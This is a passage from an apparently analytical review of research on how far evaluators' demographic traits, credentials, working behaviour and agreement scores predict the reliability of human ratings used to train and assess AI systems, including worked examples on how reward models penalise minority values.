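The same arithmetic limits what Ghafouri and colleagues can conclude from 97 people. They argue that simple screening by traits is ruled out because they found no moderate or large predictors. But they estimated that women's ratios were 0.044 higher, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 0.091. After accounting for traits, the ratios still varied between people with a standard deviation of about 0.089. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no gender gap to a gap of about one standard deviation.

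Their better evidence is the breakdown of the variance left after accounting for traits. Differences between people made up about 11% of it, and differences between themes about 51%. Most of the rest came from particular people reacting differently to particular themes. So even identifying inconsistent people perfectly would leave most of the inconsistency unexplained.

A few ratings from a person are more informative than their demographic traits. Raj first predicted everyone's scores with a single shared line, which gave a typical error of 25.5 points. Giving each person their own line, shrunk towards the average, reduced this to 23.3. Adjusting the shared line for gender would leave the error at 25.5, because it would remove only about 2 of the 651 squared points of average squared error. The individual lines predicted better than the shared one once Raj had five ratings from a person,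 but worse with about three. Even with individual lines, most of the error remains, so a person's past ratings predict their next score only modestly.

### People who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues were mainly interested in whether evaluators have stable preferences at all. They searched PRISM for people who had given scores at least 15 points apart to similar material, and found 136 pairs. In 135 of these the prompts were identical, but in only 65 were the chatbot's answers identical too. Requiring that both answers also came from the same model left 44 pairs, with an average difference of 35 points. They sorted these into four kinds:

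| Kind of inconsistency | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 from the same person |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Faulty measurement | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words got 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | A reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person got 63 and 85 |

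Each kind calls for a different response. A developer can discard scores for greetings and redesign a task that people misread. Someone who wavers over the Kanye West reply may be weighing balance against evasiveness, and both are reasonable concerns.

The proportions are less informative. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 pairs because the scores disagreed, so the table does not show how often people contradict themselves. They also judged for themselves which material people could have a real preference about. They reasoned that nobody has a real preference about a greeting so, unsurprisingly, all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges are in the first row.

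Two counts of inconsistency in PRISM differ widely. One is 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%), and the other is 24,138 of 43,933 (55%). The higher figure probably includes many legitimate differences, because the matching compares only the prompts, and an evaluator should give different scores to a good and a bad answer to the same question.

Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared people's ratings of similar prompts, using seven pairs. They considered three of the pairs equivalent, and a person's two ratings for an equivalent pair were more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person rated one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a similar request 0. In each of the other four pairs, the researchers considered one prompt clearly more harmful, and people rated it at least 15 points lower than the milder one 8%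 of the time.

Some of this depends on what counts as equivalent. Evaluators gave one reactor request an average rating of 80 and the other 65, so as a group they saw a difference that the researchers did not. For two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart.

Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms evaluators at the median of their ratio and found that the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, although they describe the full 13.2-point gap as the effect of filtering out inconsistent people.

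They also simulated a small evaluation panel by repeatedly drawing five people for each prompt and recording whether the majority rated the harm above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent evaluators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Their detailed counts, however, are 17 of 150 prompts (11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half and 11 prompts when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which is close to the reported figure, so the effect of removing inconsistent people may be nearer 11%.

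Either figure is large enough to matter for a safety system, but neither shows which verdicts were right. The more consistent evaluators were stricter, and someone who rates nearly everything on a theme as very harmful will look consistent by this measure. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting evaluators this way would improve a reward model. A developer who tried it would probably get a more cautious chatbot, and should decide beforehand whether they want one.

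### Predicting how a new person will judge

Demographic traits would be most useful for evaluators who have not judged anything yet. The studies so far describe differences among people whose judgements the researchers already had. A stricter test is to predict judgements with and without traits and see whether including traits improves the predictions.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) did this for 5,002 Americans who had labelled social media comments as toxic or not. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. For example, even if white evaluators are more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, a particular white evaluator may not be.

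Their basic model had a separate final layer for each person, trained on that person's labels, about 22 on average. They then added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education level or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people into random groups of the same sizes. The table shows the results for men and women, scored out of 100 with equal weight on toxic and harmless comments.

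| Evaluators | Individual layers only | With gender groups | With random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |

None of the differences between models was statistically significant, for gender or any other trait. Real demographic groups helped no more than random groups. This fits the idea that a group average stops being useful once a developer has enough data on the individual, but it does not settle how to treat a new recruit, because the model was trained on labels from everyone it was tested on.

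In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested predictions for new people. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment or the safety of a chatbot conversation. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open language model, to predict each person's rating. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the person's age, gender, race and education, or an ID number that linked that person's ratings.

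When the model had seen other ratings from the same people, traits improved its predictions a little and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding traits to the ID numbers made no substantial difference. For people the model had never seen, traits gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

The traits had helped with evaluators in the training data mainly because some combinations were unique. If only one evaluator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, the model can use that description to identify her and learn her habits, but what it learns doesn't apply to the next person who fits the description. A developer who tests a trait-based weighting scheme only on existing evaluators could therefore wrongly conclude that the traits predict reliability. The test should use evaluators whose judgements were all kept out of the training data, rather than held-out judgements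 from evaluators the model was trained on.

Two of the five tasks used ratings from POPQUORN, where Pei and Jurgens had found highly significant group differences. On a five-point scale, Black participants rated the politeness of emails 0.19 points higher than Asian participants, and people aged 25 to 29 rated it 0.29 points higher than the youngest group. Such differences can be real but useless for predicting a new person's rating, because people in the same group differ from one another by much more. A shift of a fifth of a point also changes the most likely rating, say from 3 to 4, for only a few emails.

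Traits that fail to predict ratings could still predict reliability. Older people could be more careful than younger ones without giving higher or lower ratings on average, and a model that predicts ratings might miss this. A different model, more traits or combinations of traits might also predict better. Still, anyone proposing to weight new evaluators by age, gender, race or education would need evidence that these traits predict reliability in people outside the original sample, and these results are a reason to doubt that they will.

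Demographic traits may be more informative when the material concerns the evaluator's own group. Orlikowski and colleagues expected group information to help more in datasets about the evaluators' own groups than in the broad collection of toxic comments they studied. The hate-speech study by Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues found an effect of this kind when the evaluator and the comment's target were both Black.

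## Do credentials and working behaviour predict reliability?

Credentials and working behaviour, such as a law degree or a habit of rushing, are more closely related to the work of judging AI outputs than age or gender, and to some extent they predict reliability better. Relevant training can make people more accurate in their own field, but among people who already have it, rank and reputation are poor guides to who is right. How people work predicts quality somewhat better, although the same behaviour can also reflect a person's age, first language, disability or equipment.

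### Reputation and accuracy

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether the most respected experts give the most accurate answers. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and plant health. The specialists ranged from near-beginners to people with 40 or more years' experience. After introducing themselves, participants privately rated from 0 to 10 how well they expected each person, including themselves, to do on factual questions about the workshop's topic. They then answered five to ten such questions, discussed their answers and answered again.

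The participants largely agreed about who the best experts were. People's ratings of themselves correlated at 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings of them, and colleagues gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience. This was true even in workshops where most participants were strangers and had heard each other speak for about a minute.

The ratings predicted accuracy only weakly. Before the discussion, higher-rated people were more accurate in four workshops and less accurate in two, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. But each workshop was small, and with 20 people even a correlation of 0.4 would not be significant. Pooling the six workshops gives a correlation between status and accuracy of about 0.19, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 0.37. Status may therefore help predict accuracy slightly, but a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than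 4% of the variance in accuracy.

Burgman and colleagues also compared the most respected person in each workshop with the group's average answer. The average did about as well or better in every workshop but one. This comparison favours the group, because it uses the group's average from after the discussion, which made people more accurate, but the respected person's answers from before it.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found something similar among political experts, noting in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that experts on a topic are not necessarily more accurate about it than non-experts. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) lists several correlations from the book. Experts who were more famous or in demand were more overconfident (0.33). Those who thought their expertise was more relevant were barely better calibrated (0.09), meaning that their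 stated probabilities were hardly any closer to how often things happened. The way experts reasoned was a better sign, as those who used phrases like "on the other hand" more often were less overconfident (0.37).

Higher academic rank and more citations did not predict greater accuracy in *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016). The two economists had thousands of online workers do a simple task under different conditions, such as higher pay or a comparison with other workers. They asked 208 academics to predict how much work people did in 15 of these conditions. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. Heavily cited academics did slightly worse than those with few citations, although the academics had expected them to do better. Academics who had published on the idea behind a condition predicted its effect no better than the rest.

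DellaVigna and Pope gave the same task to 147 PhD students, 158 undergraduates, 160 business students and 762 online workers. The PhD students were as accurate as the academics. The academics' estimates were slightly closer to the truth than the undergraduates' and much closer than the online workers'. But all the groups ranked the 15 conditions about equally well, because many online workers had guessed too low across the conditions, which made their estimates less accurate without changing the order.

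As with strict and generous scorers in PRISM, guessing too low doesn't affect comparisons, so a lay evaluator could be as good as an expert at choosing the better of two answers. However, this result may not hold for specialised topics, because most people have some idea of what motivates others to work, but far fewer can tell whether a contract clause is enforceable.

### Where credentials help

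Much of this evidence compares more eminent experts with less eminent ones, so it doesn't show how much better a pharmacist would be than a layperson at answering a question about doses, if at all. Burgman and colleagues accept that experts are generally better than lay people at estimating facts within their own field.

*Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* (2025) suggests that some credentials matter more than others. Accuracy ranged from 73.1% among people with little work experience to 85% among those with a relevant formal qualification. Only formal qualifications and confidence in one's own diagnoses had a significant effect, while years of experience and a focus on wound care did not.

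The results were similar for 76 experts on the Great Barrier Reef in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018). Those with the title "Professor" or "Doctor" did no better than the others, and neither age nor employer made a clear difference. But there was some evidence that the 54 who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than the 22 who had not. Some relevant training or research experience may help, while more of it may add little.

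One reason long experience may not help, according to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, is that people learn from experience only if the task is predictable enough to give accurate feedback. An astrologer can reason consistently and eloquently about the planets without becoming any better at prediction. Burgman and colleagues give the opposite example of weather forecasters, who find out within days whether they were right.

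By this reasoning, a programmer's experience should predict reliability better than a therapist's. Faulty code often fails quickly, whereas the effects of bad advice may take months to appear and be hard to separate from those of other causes. Evaluators may also learn little from years of evaluating chatbots, since they rarely find out what happened to the user who followed the answer they preferred.

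### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Credentials don't help predict reliability when the people who hold them disagree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 gave to invented users with problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction. After a 90-minute training session, each psychiatrist rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

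The raters agreed very little. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variance in ratings comes from real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.09 for how well an answer explained the chatbot's limits to 0.30 for active listening. By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. Disagreement was greatest on answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, where ratings deviated by about 0.60 points on average, and smallest on answers about ADHD, where they deviated by 0.46.

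In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. One asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether it would encourage the person to seek help, since a safe but cold answer might make them close the chat. The third stressed culture and context, because a response that suits one community may be wrong for another.

They disagreed most about the chatbot's limits. The psychiatrist who stressed culture gave 92% of the answers a 2, and gave high ratings only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The safety-minded psychiatrist was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. This psychiatrist rated 170 answers 4, and the other rated 163 of those 2.

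Jafari and colleagues argue that both positions are defensible and that more training would not have resolved the disagreement. The written scale gives some reason to doubt this. A 4 requires a "clear role statement", while the description of a 2 begins with "No disclaimer". The stricter psychiatrist seems to have followed this wording more closely, so a firmer instruction might have removed much of the disagreement. Whether a chatbot should have to make such a statement every time would still be a question of values.

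Giving psychiatrists more weight would raise all three raters' weights equally and leave their disagreement unchanged. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which on this scale means a partial disclaimer in an answer that is still slightly too directive, a judgment neither psychiatrist made. The study had only three raters and no lay comparison group, so it can't show whether psychiatrists judge these answers better than other people do.

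### Cooke's method

For factual questions, a developer can test experts instead of trusting their credentials. Roger Cooke set out a method for this in 1991. As Atanasov and Himmelstein describe it, experts give ranges for unknown quantities, and the analyst scores the experts on the calibration and precision of those ranges.

In the usual version, experts answer questions whose answers the analyst already knows. For each question, they give a low, a middle and a high figure, with a 5% chance that the true answer is below the low figure and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high figures, and one above the high figure. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance,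 deviate from this pattern at least as much as the expert being scored. The table assumes that true answers outside the range fall equally often below and above it.

| True answers inside the expert's ranges | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 1.00 |
| 16 of 20 | 0.62 |
| 14 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 12 of 20 | 0.006 |

An expert could always be right by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration falls below a chosen cut-off get no weight. Suppose one expert's ranges contain 18 of the 20 answers, and an overconfident colleague's ranges contain only 12 but earn twice the information score. The well-calibrated expert still gets more than 80 times as much weight. Small differences in the number of answers captured mean less, because even a perfectly calibrated expert has about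 a 13% chance of capturing 16 or fewer.

Developers could adapt the method by asking evaluators how sure they are of each answer to a gold question. An evaluator who is right 70% of the time and knows which answers are doubtful is more useful than one who is right just as often but always certain. Evidence from forecasting suggests that the benefit may be modest if the test questions differ from the real work. In two samples that Atanasov and Himmelstein cite, overconfidence on a political quiz had a correlation of about 0.15 with later forecasting errors. The number of correct quiz answers was a slightly weaker predictor, at about 0.10.

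### Clicks, pauses and scrolling

A developer can also look at how people work. Rzeszotarski and Kittur, in *Instrumenting the Crowd* (2011), wrote a program that recorded every click, key press, scroll, mouse movement and change of window on a task page. From these records they calculated measures such as the time before a worker began typing, the number of different keys used and the number of times the worker pasted text. In their example, a lazy worker labelling a picture types two tags in quick succession, while a diligent one scrolls back to look at the picture between tags.

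They tried this on three tasks on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, using the logs to predict the quality of each submission.

| Task | Submissions | People | Correlation between predicted and actual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick the nouns in a list of 40 words | 185 | 21 | 0.33 |
| Write tags for four pictures | 114 | 52 | 0.59 |
| Read a passage and answer questions | 63 | 45 | 0.26 |

On the picture task, a program using the logs also identified cheating with 93% accuracy. But only 17 of the 114 submissions involved cheating, so labelling every submission as honest would have been 85% accurate.

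When Rzeszotarski and Kittur included each worker's identity in the model's data for the noun lists, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.89. The 21 workers had completed about nine lists each, so the model could predict a worker's score on one list from their scores on others. This track record was far more informative than the clicks. Even without identities, the model may have distinguished workers by their habits. A model trained only on the reading task gives better evidence that the logs reflect effort. Its predictions for the noun task had a correlation of 0.49 with the actual scores.

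Time spent on a task is the easiest behaviour to log, but its relationship to accuracy depends on who is working. DellaVigna and Pope found that online workers who took longer made more accurate numerical predictions, but they found no such consistent pattern among students or academics. Academics who took longer were worse at ranking the conditions. Some people may have left the page open while doing something else. Paying online workers more for accuracy made no difference, so the slower workers may have done better for reasons other than effort.

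Workers may start to imitate whatever behaviour a developer rewards. If scrolling raises an evaluator's weight, people who learn this can scroll without reading. Rzeszotarski and Kittur made the simplest form of this harder by counting a long run of scrolling as one event. Attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, are harder to fake, but honest people sometimes fail them too.

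### Spotting good forecasters early

Organisers of forecasting tournaments have a problem similar to that of a developer with new evaluators. They want to give good forecasters more weight, but may have to wait months to learn whose predictions were right. Meanwhile, they can track how people revise their forecasts. Atanasov (2021) describes a study of more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions, which measured how often people changed their forecasts, by how much, and how often they re-entered the same number.

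The best forecasters made frequent, small changes to their forecasts. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, people who updated more often tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of 0.32), and people who made large changes tended to make larger errors (0.45 on a separate set of questions). Re-entering the same forecast was, on its own, almost unrelated to accuracy. People who spent longer on the platform also tended to make smaller errors (0.30).

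Organisers can also score people by how close their forecasts are to the group's average. In one study, this score correlated at 0.44 with accuracy on other questions. Like other agreement scores, it is useful only when the crowd is usually right.

An evaluator who compares two answers once leaves no series of revisions to study. The nearest equivalent might be changing a choice after rereading the answers, but the forecasting results don't show whether such a change reflects care or uncertainty.

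### What happens when a developer removes suspected spammers

Developers often look for careless evaluators by checking their judgements, assuming that someone who disagrees with everybody else is probably not trying. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, using tasks where honest people disagree. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered were suitable, mostly because researchers rarely keep the answers of people they have identified as spammers.

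One dataset was DICES-350, in which 123 people rated 350 items for safety on a three-point scale. Its creators had identified 19 of the raters as spammers. The other came from a survey in which 207 workers on Amazon's platform, 40 of them spammers, used a seven-point scale to answer 16 questions about their experience of the work.

Fleisig and colleagues scored every evaluator with three methods, and then removed the lowest scorers, a few at a time:

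- MACE is a statistical model related to the Dawid-Skene method. It assumes that each person either gives the true answer or follows a personal spamming habit, such as always choosing "safe", and estimates how often they do each.
- CrowdTruth scores people by their agreement with other individuals and with the overall result, and penalises disagreement less on ambiguous items.
- The third method is a person's average Cohen's kappa with every other evaluator.

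On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than removing nobody, so at every cut-off at least half of the people removed were honest. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa were more accurate than removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10% of people, and were most accurate when they removed about 2% to 4%, or three to five people. CrowdTruth soon became less accurate than removing nobody as it removed more people.

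The researchers also compared each item's average rating after filtering with its average from the honest evaluators alone. On the survey, removing fewer than 5% of people changed the difference between these averages little, but removing more increased it. On DICES-350, CrowdTruth distorted the averages much faster than the other methods. All three methods also tended to make the remaining answers less varied, whereas removing people at random did not. Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend removing fewer than 5% of evaluators with these methods, even though 15% to 19% of the people in these datasets were spammers.

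The methods failed partly because they are suited to detecting spammers who answer at random. Most of the real spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and the few who stood out were less random than honest evaluators because they gave nearly the same answer every time. In simulations, all three methods caught spammers who clicked at random. When the simulated spammers always gave the most common answer, CrowdTruth and kappa missed them on both datasets, while MACE caught them perfectly on DICES-350 but failed on the survey.

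Raw agreement can make a spammer look more reliable than any honest evaluator. Suppose that 70% of honest evaluators call each answer safe, though not always the same people. Two honest evaluators will agree 58% of the time, while a spammer who always clicks "safe" will agree with an honest evaluator 70% of the time. Kappa corrects the spammer's score to zero, but an honest person with unusual views can score just as low.

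Removing everyone with repetitive answers would not be safe either. The psychiatrist who gave 92% of the answers a 2 for explaining the chatbot's limits would look like a spammer by this measure, but was applying a strict standard. The spammer labels in the two datasets are also imperfect, because the people who assigned them looked partly at answer patterns. Repetitive spammers may stand out in the data because they were the easiest to notice. Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding other evidence, such as working time and test questions with clear answers.

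### When a trait stands in for another

Credentials and working behaviour can both be proxies, which are seemingly neutral features that carry information about group membership. A degree costs money and years without full pay, so giving more weight to evaluators with degrees may favour people from richer families. A developer in one country may give no weight to a licence from another. Someone working in a second language may read more slowly and correct more typing errors.

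Computer logs also carry information about people's bodies. Rzeszotarski and Kittur cite earlier work that used such logs to predict age and cognitive impairment. In their example, the lazy worker moves between boxes with the tab key and the diligent one clicks with the mouse. But a blind person using a screen reader, or someone who can't hold a mouse steady, may also rely on the tab key. Logs can also be missing because of a person's equipment. Across their three tasks, 28 of 390 submissions arrived without usable logs, at least partly because some browsers didn't send them. A developer who treated missing logs as suspicious would penalise people for their software.

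A feature can predict accuracy overall even if it is only a proxy for group membership. Suppose half of the evaluators are native speakers, who are 84% accurate on gold questions, and half are non-native speakers, who are 76% accurate. Within each group, fast and slow evaluators are equally accurate, but 80% of native speakers work fast and only 30% of non-native speakers do. Fast evaluators will then be 82% accurate on average and slow evaluators 78%. A developer who knows only the evaluators' speed will give slow ones about a sixth less log-odds weight, which underweights slow native speakers and overweights fast non-native speakers.

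To check for this, a developer needs gold-question scores and some information about group membership, which evaluators could provide voluntarily. Four comparisons are useful:

1. See how well the logs or credentials predict group membership. If they do no better than chance, they are probably not a proxy for that group.
2. Check whether the feature still predicts accuracy within each group. In the example, speed would not.
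3. Compare the weights of people from different groups who have the same accuracy. A consistent gap means that the feature is penalising one group for something other than its errors.
4. Where possible, have the same people work on different equipment. If someone's weight falls when they switch from a laptop to a phone but their answers are just as good, the weight is partly measuring the phone.

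Deleting the language column wouldn't help, because speed would still correlate with language. The developer could instead compare each person's speed with their usual speed, which might reveal when somebody is rushing without penalising those who are always slow. If a feature predicts accuracy within every group but also lowers one group's average weight, the developer can't decide whether to use it from the statistics alone.

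Small groups are hard to check. If only five evaluators use screen readers, the developer can't learn much about screen-reader users in general, but can still give each of the five more gold questions.

### How many gold questions a predictor is worth

To compare these predictors with a track record, we can return to the earlier example in which evaluators' true accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. A score on n gold questions then deserves a weight of n / (n + 28), and the square root of this number is the correlation between the score and true accuracy. For ten questions, the correlation is 0.51. Turning the formula round, a predictor with correlation r is worth about

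28 × r² / (1 − r²)

gold questions. The table applies this to the correlations in this section and to some others that Atanasov and Himmelstein collected, ignoring their signs.

| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy | Gold questions it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Level of education, among forecasters | 0.03 to 0.13 | Less than 1 |
| Academic citation record (h-index) | 0.00 to 0.15 | Less than 1 |
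| Reputation among colleagues | 0.19 | 1 |
| Time spent on forecasts | 0.30 | 3 |
| Mouse and keyboard logs | 0.26 to 0.59 | 2 to 15 |
| Frequent changes to forecasts | 0.32 to 0.49 | 3 to 9 |
| Small changes to forecasts | 0.45 to 0.49 | 7 to 9 |
| Score on ten gold questions | 0.51 | 10 |

These conversions are rough, since the correlations come from different tasks. Most of them also understate the link with true ability, because the tests of accuracy were noisy. If half of the variance in the workshop scores was noise, for example, reputation would be worth two gold questions instead of one. The figures for logs may be too high, because they describe how well the record of one submission predicts the quality of that same submission, which is easier than predicting a person's future work.

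Even a single question can help predict reliability if it is close to the real task. DellaVigna and Pope asked people to predict the effect of one simple pay rate, which they could work out from results they had already seen. Students and online workers who were 100 points closer on this question were about 30 points closer on the others. For academics the difference was only 9 points. DellaVigna and Pope also combined such scores with measures of effort and confidence to pick out the top 20% of undergraduates and PhD students, whose errors on other questions were 15% smaller than the academics'.

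Behaviour is most valuable when the correct answers are slow to arrive. In one forecasting tournament, records of people's past forecasting became more informative than tests of their reasoning and knowledge once about 20 questions had been settled. The number of forecasts a person had made was the most useful item in those records until about 40 questions had been settled, when past accuracy overtook it. Most participants had answered only some of those questions and had waited months for the results, whereas a developer with gold questions can score a new evaluator on the first day.

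## When evaluators disagree about values

Gold questions, which have known answers, are the best guide to a new evaluator's accuracy, but nobody can write one about a contested issue. On those issues, a developer can only compare evaluators with one another, and the usual preference models treat any lasting difference from the shared reward as unreliability. Some researchers would instead use evaluators' traits to give extra weight to members of a group that a message targets.

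### How a different value becomes a low score

Suppose a majority and a minority of evaluators are equally careful, each with a scale parameter of 1. They compare pairs of answers that differ by one point of reward. On three quarters of the prompts, both groups prefer the same answer. On the rest, which might be about abortion or religion, they prefer opposite answers just as strongly.

Under the choice formula, each evaluator picks the answer they prefer 73.1% of the time. The developer now fits a model in which everybody shares the majority's reward. Minority evaluators pick the majority's favourite 73.1% of the time on the agreed prompts and 26.9% of the time on the contested ones. Overall, the rate is

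0.75 × 0.731 + 0.25 × 0.269 = 0.616

The model has only one number, β, with which to explain this rate. Because every reward gap is 1, the best fit is the β that predicts it exactly:

1 / (1 + exp(−β)) = 0.616, so β = log(0.616 / 0.384) = 0.47

The minority were just as careful as the majority, but their votes now count for less than half as much on every prompt. If half the prompts are contested, β is 0, as it would be for someone flipping a coin. If three quarters are contested, β is −0.47, and the model treats a minority vote for one answer as evidence for the other. Liu and colleagues interpret a β at or below zero as "non-expert or even adversarial behavior", so their coefficients for PRISM traits may partly reflect evaluators' values. Stronger convictions make the error worse. If a quarter of the prompts are contested and the gap is 3 points instead of 1, the minority's estimated scale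 falls to 0.33.

The figure of 0.47 assumes that the majority alone determines the reward. When a developer estimates the reward and the scales together, the minority's votes also affect the reward, so the result depends on the minority's size. In the table, a quarter of the prompts are contested and the majority's scale is fixed at 1. The last two columns give the reward model's lead for the majority's answer on contested prompts.

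| Minority's share of evaluators | Minority's estimated scale | Lead if everyone's scale is 1 | Lead with estimated scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 40% | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

Evaluators in small minorities get the lowest scales. The reward model would have favored the majority's preferences on contested prompts anyway, but the estimated scales make it more confident in those preferences.

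Models that estimate competence without an answer key have the same problem. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 evaluators labelling 500 yes-or-no items, with five labels per item. One group contained 80% of the evaluators and another contained 20%. As the groups disagreed on more items, the Dawid-Skene method, the related MACE model and simple majority voting still recovered the majority's opinions but increasingly missed the minority's. MACE's estimates of competence correlated at 0.58 with the true values, compared with 0.81 for a model that knew each evaluator's group and allowed each group its own answers. The simulation favours that model because it assumes that all careful members of a group agree.

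Giving everyone a scale of 1 would remove the penalty, but the reward model still wouldn't learn what people want on average. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) imagine three equally common types of user comparing summaries. The first type values a long summary at 4 points, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values a short one at 4, a medium one at 1 and a long one at 0. The third values a medium one at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries average 1.33 points and medium ones average 1. Yet a medium summary gets 50.3% of the votes against either of the others, so direct preference optimisation ranks it first, because votes record which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can recover the average reward from anonymous votes, so a developer who wants it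 must at least record which votes came from the same person.

### Dialect, toxicity and safety

Research on offensive language offers some of the clearest evidence of such disagreement. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two collections of tweets, about 125,000 in all, that researchers had used to train hate-speech detectors. The more a tweet's vocabulary resembled African American English, the more likely crowdworkers were to label it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in one collection) or abusive (0.35 in the other).

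This doesn't prove that the labels were wrong, because the tweets could also have differed in content. But a classifier trained on the first collection flagged 46% of the African American English tweets that the crowdworkers had not considered offensive, compared with 9% of such tweets in white-aligned English.

In their 2022 study, Sap and colleagues had 641 Americans rate how offensive 15 posts were and answer questions about their own attitudes. Black participants found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white participants did, at 3.85 compared with 3.59 out of 5. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found these posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. Those scores account for about 26% of the variation between people, compared with about 1% for race. In a second study with 571 posts and fewer ratings of each, the associations with beliefs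 were weaker but in the same direction.

DICES-350, one of the two datasets from the study of suspected spammers, extended this work to chatbots. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, showed raters conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. After they removed the suspected spammers, the majority's verdict differed from that of Google's safety experts on 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4% it was the other way round.

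A developer who used the expert labels as an answer key would conclude that ordinary raters miss many dangers. Some raters probably do, but the experts also write the rating guidelines, so part of the gap between the two groups may reflect company policy. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to distinguish sincere beliefs from rater error and badly designed tasks.

### How much of the disagreement belongs to groups

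Careless mistakes explain only some of the disagreement in preference data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 in which people disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. Disagreement can also persist as more people answer, which *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) says earlier research found for judgments about whether one sentence follows from another.

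Demographic groups account for a small part of the remaining differences between raters. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), adding demographic traits improved the statistical model of safety ratings in all except two datasets, but reduced the unexplained differences between raters by only about 5% on average. In *PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues later analysed, 24 predictors based on demographic and psychological traits and their combinations together explained 6.9% of the variance in ratings.

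Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, tried to separate disagreement that grouping the raters could explain from disagreement that it could not. They measured polarisation, which is 0 when the ratings of a comment have one peak and rises towards 1 as a second, separate peak grows. If six people rate a comment 1 and four rate it 5, polarisation is 4/6, or 0.67. They then searched for any group of at least three raters, real or hypothetical, whose ratings had a single peak. Many comments had no such group in two datasets with five or six ratings per comment, but every comment had one in both DICES datasets.

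This contrast probably reflects the number of ratings more than the disagreement. DICES raters chose between "yes", "no" and "unsure", so any seven of them must include three who gave the same answer, and those three count as a group without polarisation. The search for such a group could therefore hardly fail with more than 70 ratings per conversation, but with five it often will, even if a larger sample would have revealed two clear camps. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos suspect that the relevant groups were missing from the smaller samples.

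Their second measure, which is more useful, compares polarisation within a real group, such as women, with polarisation within random groups of the same size. The scores were statistically significant for race in three of the four datasets, and for being a man or a woman in two. Scores can range from −1 to 1, and all the significant ones in DICES were within 0.133 of zero. The largest, 0.53 for transgender raters in another dataset, is based on only 31 ratings. The direction of the scores is uncertain because the published formula gives a positive score where the explanation implies a negative one.

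Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also found that estimates improved little beyond 20 raters per comment. MultiPref has only about four judgements per comparison, which is too few to show whether a dissenting vote on a particular pair is a mistake or the view of a sizeable minority.

### The case for extra weight

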